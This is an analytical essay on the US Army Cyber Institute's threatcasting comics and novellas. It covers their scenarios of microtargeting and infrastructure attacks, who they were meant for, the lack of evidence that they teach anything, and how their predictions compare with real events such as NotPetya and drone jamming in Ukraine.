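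The Army Cyber Institute's *Hidden Stratagem* is about microtargeting, the use of data about individuals to decide what message each of them sees. In her introduction, Dawson (2023) argues that Americans' digital privacy is a matter of national security, because an enemy can also use the data that companies collect for advertising to find and influence particular people. She imagines North Korea blackmailing a missile operator, or a defence contractor targeting a senior officer to win a sale.

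She also blames Section 230, the American law that protects internet companies from liability, for leaving them unregulated. This argument is weaker because Section 230 mainly concerns what users post, and Congress could restrict data collection without changing it.

The story opens with a submarine, the *Kastel Roger*, losing power on its maiden voyage while it tests an experimental nuclear battery for deep-sea mining off Atropia, another fictional state. It sinks to the sea floor, and somebody elsewhere reports that everything went to plan. A week later, a visitor calls on an executive at the new Donovian offices of Periodic, a Silicon Valley company whose AI, Gyges One, holds more data on people and companies than any other system. (In Plato, Gyges has a ring that makes him invisible.) The visitor describes how someone could acquire Atropia's mineral rights without firing a shot. The executive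 insists that Periodic would have noticed, but the visitor replies that Periodic's own system provided much of the access, through cat videos and fantasy football that became a way into the mining company.

Captain Roberts's enemies spent a year turning one man, whereas the attack in *Hidden Stratagem* relies on many people each doing something slightly out of character, none of whom need be a traitor. Dawson gives the example of a long-serving employee who leaves for a better-paid job, which alarms nobody. She calls the combined result "death by a thousand cuts from an unseen knife". Employees also leave like this for innocent reasons, so if any such resignation could be part of an attack, investigators are in Jeff's position with Ritter, but with thousands of people to worry about.

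Her preferred remedy is to collect less data, which has the advantage that nobody has to guess who is being manipulated. In one of the book's essays, Majors Maggie Smith and Nick Starck support this remedy with a real example. The fitness app Strava can reveal where service members exercise, and therefore where forces are. *Microtargeting Unmasked* (Lindsay, Brown and colleagues, 2023) extended the same concern to law enforcement.

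### The Great Attack

The other book from 2023, Johnson's *The Great Attack: Survivors' Tales*, illustrates *Future Implications of Emerging Disruptive Technologies on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2022 study by Vanatta, Johnson and colleagues. They looked ahead to 2040 and asked how new technologies could make such weapons more lethal or have similar effects themselves. They concluded that attackers could combine several technologies against food, energy and transport, perhaps so slowly that nobody would notice for a long time. They also expected people to blame attacks on the wrong party, which could turn a regional conflict into a global one and eventually into a nuclear war.

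Johnson's comic is a set of recollections recorded for the twentieth anniversary of an attack on the United States in the summer of 2027. By that summer, the country has been at war for almost two years, but the fighting has barely touched North America. Wildfires are burning in the West after years of drought, and there are rumours that the enemy started them. Then the firefighting drones begin flying to the wrong places.

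On the night of 5 August, attackers corrupt the code in battery charging stations, which overheat and catch fire. Many firefighters are away in the West, and others have lost the batteries in their own vehicles, so the suburbs burn. Meanwhile, hospital equipment stops working or sounds constant alarms, and hacked refrigerators ruin blood supplies and medicines. Implants start to fail, and fake videos show frightened patients how to take them out.

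The power grid begins to fail at noon on 6 August. Early evidence suggests that a third party, rather than the wartime enemy, has taken the opportunity to attack. Hackers make smart buildings draw more electricity than the power companies can supply, much as refrigerators were made to order milk in the 2016 workshop. Emergency call centres go down, and then companies and banks lose their data. The stock market collapses and the dollar becomes worthless. For weeks there is no power and little food, and riots and disease kill many of those who survived the fires.

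The comic keeps the study's main idea, that several attacks on civilian systems can together have the same effect as a bomb. It also keeps the uncertainty about who is responsible. In the foreword, Vanatta describes three phases of a nuclear attack: the initial shock, the deaths that follow, and damage that lasts for generations. Johnson's plot goes through all three. The survivors end up distrusting technology, and some do not want children.

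The science is simpler than in the study. The afterword mentions quantum technology and hypersonics, but the attackers in the comic mostly hack things that readers already know, such as chargers and medical implants. Johnson also moves the attack from 2040 to 2027, only four years after publication, and compresses a campaign that could last years into one summer. These changes make the story easier to follow, but they leave out the slow attack that nobody detects, which would be hard to draw.

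The nuclear danger is a bigger omission. Vanatta and colleagues worried that a country might retaliate against the wrong enemy, or become readier to use nuclear weapons because of what the new technologies could do. In the comic, a second attacker joins a war already under way, which is the sort of confusion they had in mind, but nobody retaliates. The survivors wait in vain for the government or the military to act.

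Johnson adds the survivors. The narrator was a doctoral student in 2027 and lived because of a summer fellowship in an old missile silo. The narrator had studied John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, the 1946 account of six people who survived the atomic bomb, which the comic quotes near the end. The grid fails on the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. These pages show better than a list of vulnerable infrastructure could what losing a hospital or a bank would mean to a family.

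They also suggest very little that readers could do. One survivor recalls that there was "no way of fixing it or fighting back", whereas the study recommends wargames, regulation and closer cooperation within NATO. Threatcasting is supposed to produce gates, and the plot has room for several. Fire services could keep some vehicles that don't depend on the charging network, and hospitals could practise working without their own networks. Instead, the Institute asks in the afterword what the "playbook" should be.

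The second novella on weapons of mass destruction does not seem to have come out. The Threatcasting Lab's online list is little help in checking this, because in May 2026 it was still missing both *The Great Attack* and *Hidden Stratagem*. There is no sign of any new title from the Institute between 2024 and December 2026.

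## How the novels reached readers and what is known of their effect

Anyone can read the novels for free on the Threatcasting Lab's website, which also offers motion comics (video versions of comics). West Point keeps copies in its online repository, which classifies Johnson's *Silent Ruin* as "Art".

The repository also has a book that the Lab doesn't list, Johnson's *Material Loss* (2023). It is set in 2041, when "nefarious actors" have worked out how to use widely adopted disruptive technologies to overturn the world order. This is evidently the second novella on weapons of mass destruction that the Institute had ordered, so all three books came out after all.

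Much of the press coverage in 2018 drew on a single article by Stephen Cass of IEEE Spectrum, who interviewed Vanatta and Johnson. Crowder and WORLD both took their quotations from it. The security blogger Marc Handelman (2018) also got the news from it. In *The Manga of the Cyber Army of the United States of America*, he summed up *Dark Hammer* as "ten pages of go-get-em-cyber-cyber-cyber" and named it the day's must-read. The Futures Centre, in *US Army uses science fiction prototyping to illustrate the dangers of cyberwarfare*, reported that the comics were free to download but gave the title of *Silent Ruin* as "Silent Run".

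Neither the Lab nor West Point seems to have published download figures, and there is no public record of how many copies the Army printed, if any.

### Intended and actual readers

The makers have named a wide range of intended readers. Vanatta spoke in 2018 of junior soldiers and young officers, but Vanatta and Johnson's paper from the same year focused more on senior leaders. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Ross, who led the Institute's threatcasting project in January 2019, told the U.S. Army news service that the novellas were for whole organisations and individual soldiers, and the headline added soldiers' families. The notice for the three later books, quoted by Inside Defense, extended the audience to NATO and "the broader community".

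These readers can respond to the same threat in very different ways. A tank driver can report that a tank has missed its software update, while a general can order that no tank deploys without one. A soldier's husband can call the bank when a mortgage payment goes missing. But each novella has one set of questions for all of them.

The people known to have read the comics are mostly journalists and the analysts they called. Peter Singer, later credited on *Invisible Force*, told Trench Art that the scenario in *Silent Ruin* was "all too realistic". Readers in Romania heard about the plot because it involved their country. Least is known about the group Vanatta named first, because no private or lieutenant seems to have told a reporter what they thought of any of the books.

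### What the makers wanted

Vanatta told IEEE Spectrum that the Institute's mission is to prevent "strategic surprise for the Army". Vanatta and Johnson quote Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, who told West Point cadets in 2011 that since Vietnam the United States had "never once gotten it right" when predicting its next military engagement. Given that record, it is reasonable to stop trying to predict the next war and instead have officers think about unfamiliar ways they could lose one.

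The goal described in the forewords and interviews is usually smaller. In Johnson's *Hero*, Vanatta writes that the story is "meant to spark these conversations" about risk and innovation. Johnson told Scott that the comics weren't there "to scare people and disempower them", and that he wanted readers to discuss what they could do about the threats. Such discussion is easy to start but does little for the Army by itself, since officers can discuss *Silent Ruin* and then change nothing.

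Ross wanted the comics to do more than prompt conversation. He told the U.S. Army news service that technical reports "do not translate as well to the audiences we are looking to influence", and that the comics help leaders picture a scenario and retain its lessons. Whether they help leaders learn in this way could be tested.

### In the classroom

Vanatta called the first books an experiment and told Scott that she would show them to course instructors at West Point that summer to see whether the books would be useful in the autumn's lessons. There is no public record of what the instructors thought or of which courses or units, if any, used the books. The Threatcasting Lab's website has a "Classroom" section, which shows an interest in teaching but not that a West Point course assigned the comics.

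The best-documented use by a student involves a workshop scenario rather than a comic. According to Vanatta and Johnson, the cadet Nolan Hedglin wrote an honours thesis in mathematics in 2018 on how to turn threatcasting futures into agent-based models, which are computer simulations in which many people and devices interact, each following their own rules. Hedglin started with a future called "Two Days After Tuesday", modelling users, attackers and defenders with various pieces of technology between them. The plan was to run the simulation to look for new ways to reduce the threat.

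Simulation deals with a weakness of the comics, which show only one outcome. The researcher can give the defenders a back-up system, run the attack again and see whether it still succeeds. The result depends on the rules the researcher chose, but other people can inspect and argue about those rules. Hedglin had begun only a proof of concept when Vanatta and Johnson described the work.

According to the Information Professionals Association, the later order was partly meant to support insider-threat training. But the Institute's titles are missing from DHRA's *Threat Lab Toolkit*, a Pentagon collection of insider-threat materials from a different group with a confusingly similar name. The toolkit does have a section for novels and graphic novels, with titles such as *Dangerous Disclosure* (2020) and *Digital Discernment* (2022).

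The toolkit also suggests what an instructor needs. One of its exercises for leaders comes with a facilitator guide, a participant guide and slides. DCSA, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency, likewise lists a facilitation guide for each of the three seasons of its *Vigilance* videos. An instructor using *Engineering a Traitor* would have only a page of questions and would have to work out the rest of the lesson. Many would manage this well, but a busy sergeant might choose the videos.

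### Whether readers learn anything

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the series. Ross offered no evidence that leaders retain the lessons. Scott reports that Vanatta agreed the novellas had proven effective at showing people the future, but in the same article Vanatta was still waiting to find out whether instructors wanted them.

A military academy could test the novels' effect without much difficulty, since it gets a new class of cadets every year. One group could read *Silent Ruin* while another read a two-page memo with the same facts. A month later, an instructor could ask both groups what they would do about a tank that had missed its maintenance. The second group needs the memo because a comparison with cadets who had read nothing would only show that people who have heard of a problem know more about it than people who haven't.

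Liptak's *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war* quotes the novelist August Cole, Singer's co-author, as saying that the desire to finish a novel grows as the reader gets deeper into it, which is "not always true with a white paper". This is a convincing reason to expect a novel to hold readers better, and perhaps the 71-page *Invisible Force* too. It applies less to a five-page comic, because five pages are easy to finish in almost any form. The comic's advantage would have to come from the pictures or the characters.

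For some of the stories, a memory test would also fail to show whether readers had learned the lesson. According to the repository's summary of Johnson's *Insider Threat*, erratic behaviour doesn't automatically make someone a threat, and soldiers shouldn't spend their days suspecting their colleagues. A class that remembered every detail of Ritter's walks around the reservoir might still report many unhappy but harmless people. To find out whether the comic did any good, the Army would have to count false alarms as well as useful reports, and ask whether anyone had offered help to a struggling colleague.

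### Objections to military fiction

Liptak's survey of military science fiction is favourable, but he concedes that for every cellphone or communications satellite writers foresee, they produce "innumerable duds". People who promote the genre tend to mention only the successes. In the foreword to a NATO anthology, General Jeffrey Lofgren listed aeroplanes, submarines and cellphones as things that appeared in fiction first. Such a list can't show how often writers are right without a count of their failed predictions.

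Liptak replies that the stories help strategists find the next questions to ask, and the Institute would say much the same. The Threatcasting Lab states on its website that the events are imaginary. But even with this disclaimer, a vivid story may seem more likely than it is. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable, because all the details have to come true together. The plot of *Silent Ruin* depends on five things: robots start a war by accident, jamming brings down the American drones, a commander sends crewed tanks to look, those tanks have a particular flaw, and the enemy knows about it. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, which is generous, the whole sequence would have about a 17 per cent chance.

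The novels' makers are susceptible to this too. Dawson told Army Times that the team behind *Invisible Force* could "easily see" something like its plot happening within ten years, but how easily people can imagine an event is a poor guide to how likely it is, especially when they have just spent months drawing it. Dawson was more cautious about the technology, saying that deepfakes good enough to fool the national security apparatus would take time to develop and that there were already plenty of ways to manipulate reality without them. In the book, for example, Donovia backs up its vaccine rumour by hacking the refrigerated vans so that the vaccines do spoil.

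Part of a comic's scenario can be useful even if the whole scenario never comes true. For example, an army that loses its drones to jamming is in trouble even if nobody hacks its tanks. Singer told Trench Art that fiction lets people explore "what if's" and reaches more readers than a memorandum.

Ernest Swinton's *The Defence of Duffer's Drift* (1904) shows what the Institute could have done with the form. As Liptak describes it, the book was written for junior officers and follows Lieutenant Backsight Forethought, who has to defend a river crossing in the Boer War. He has six dreams about the defence, failing in different ways and learning from his mistakes each time. Readers can therefore see a remedy tried out, which is the purpose of the gates in a threatcasting workshop. *Silent Ruin* shows only one failure. A second version, in which the crews had updated their tanks and something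 else went wrong, would have added five pages and taught readers much more.

Official fiction can also promote a policy. Colonel George Chesney wrote *The Battle of Dorking* in 1871 to warn Britain against complacency after Germany's successes in the Franco-Prussian War, and warnings of this kind usually come with a request. In the foreword to Johnson's *Dark Hammer*, Vanatta writes that cyber and electronic warfare "must become just another option" for commanders, and the story that follows shows such a weapon working. She may well be right, but this is a position on how the Army should fight, from an institute that works on cyber warfare, in a booklet that is supposed to open a discussion.

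The first edition of *Silent Ruin* has a similar problem. Trench Art quotes the afterword, in which Lieutenant Colonel J. Lane warns that adversaries will take every chance to get ahead while Americans are "reluctant to implement autonomous capabilities". But the war in the story begins when autonomous forces on both sides stray from their plans, so a reader could just as reasonably conclude that the reluctance is wise. Lane also wants the Army to harden its own systems, which fits the plot much better.

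Foreign readers had some reason to discount the disclaimer in *Silent Ruin*, since an Army institute had published the comic. The Romanian episode shows how quickly an invented war can become a news story about a real country's intentions. Changing the names to Yugaria and Razkavia was a sensible answer, but it removed one source of realism. Singer had called the scenario realistic because of Russia's habit of bullying its neighbours, and Razkavia has no history for readers to judge by. The enemy's identity hardly matters, though, for a lesson about jamming and software maintenance.

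### Three stories and what has happened since

The stories are set in 2027, so it is too early to check them against that year's events. But by December 2026, enough had happened to judge whether they drew readers' attention to real weaknesses.

*Engineering a Traitor* is realistic about how adversaries approach soldiers. According to AUSA's *Soldiers Sharpen Skills at Cyber Shield 2025*, the Army's deputy chief of staff for intelligence warned the whole force that foreign adversaries are "increasingly" using social media and fake job offers to get sensitive information from soldiers and their families. They also approach soldiers in gaming chats, and Captain Roberts gives away his secrets to an online friend of this kind. But a fake job offer also works on people who are doing fine and would like to earn more. A soldier who had learned from the comic to look out for lonely, embittered colleagues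 might overlook a cheerful one who is in touch with a new recruiter.

Part of this weakness was known before the comic was drawn. The U.S. Army's *Cyber Threat Vignettes* include the case of "Robin Sage", an invented cyber expert who made contacts online and received private documents to review and invitations to speak at conferences. At 25, she claimed ten years' experience in a job that didn't exist, and she shared her name with a Special Forces exercise. Several people became suspicious and tried to check her phone number, email addresses or connection with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

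This is a more practical lesson for soldiers than the comic because it includes a list of things to check. The list wouldn't help Roberts, however, because his attackers take over his real relatives' accounts. Johnson was ahead of the training in showing attackers who pose as people the victim knows. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues were deepfakes. The employee had doubted the first message but was reassured by the familiar faces. The comic's year-long campaign to ruin one man's life, and the missiles at the end of it, remain fiction as far as anyone knows.

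*Silent Ruin* was right about jamming. The Army had already admitted in 2017 to "25 years of inattention" to electronic warfare, as Trench Art points out, so the comic was spreading a lesson that specialists knew. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides have jammed each other's drones on a large scale, and some drones now trail a long optical fibre because an enemy can't jam signals sent along it. The fibre is a gate in the threatcasting sense, and a better one than sending a tank crew to investigate.

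The comic was much less helpful about how tanks would be lost. It blamed a faulty software patch, but in Ukraine mines, artillery, missiles and explosive drones have destroyed a great many tanks. A crew that followed the comic's lesson would have kept its software in order but might still have had nothing over the engine to stop a drone costing a few hundred dollars. Ground robots did come into use, though at first mainly to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, not to storm buildings like the consulate in the comic.

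The real event closest to *11.25.27* came before the comic. In June 2017, on the eve of a public holiday in Ukraine, Russian military hackers spread destructive software through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software reached the shipping company Maersk and stopped work at port terminals in several countries. Johnson's story also has a holiday, a port and a dependence on software, so it focuses on a realistic threat, including to the military, whose cargo often passes through the same commercial ports.

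The tweet about turkey is the doubtful part. It gives readers something they can avoid doing, which is useful in a training comic, but the attackers in 2017 didn't need anyone at a port to say anything, because they used software that companies had installed to file their taxes. In an attack like that, the loading would have stopped even if Lieutenant Jenkins had confiscated every phone on the dock. The people who could have prevented it were those who decided which outside programs could connect to the port's network and whether the port could load a ship without that network.
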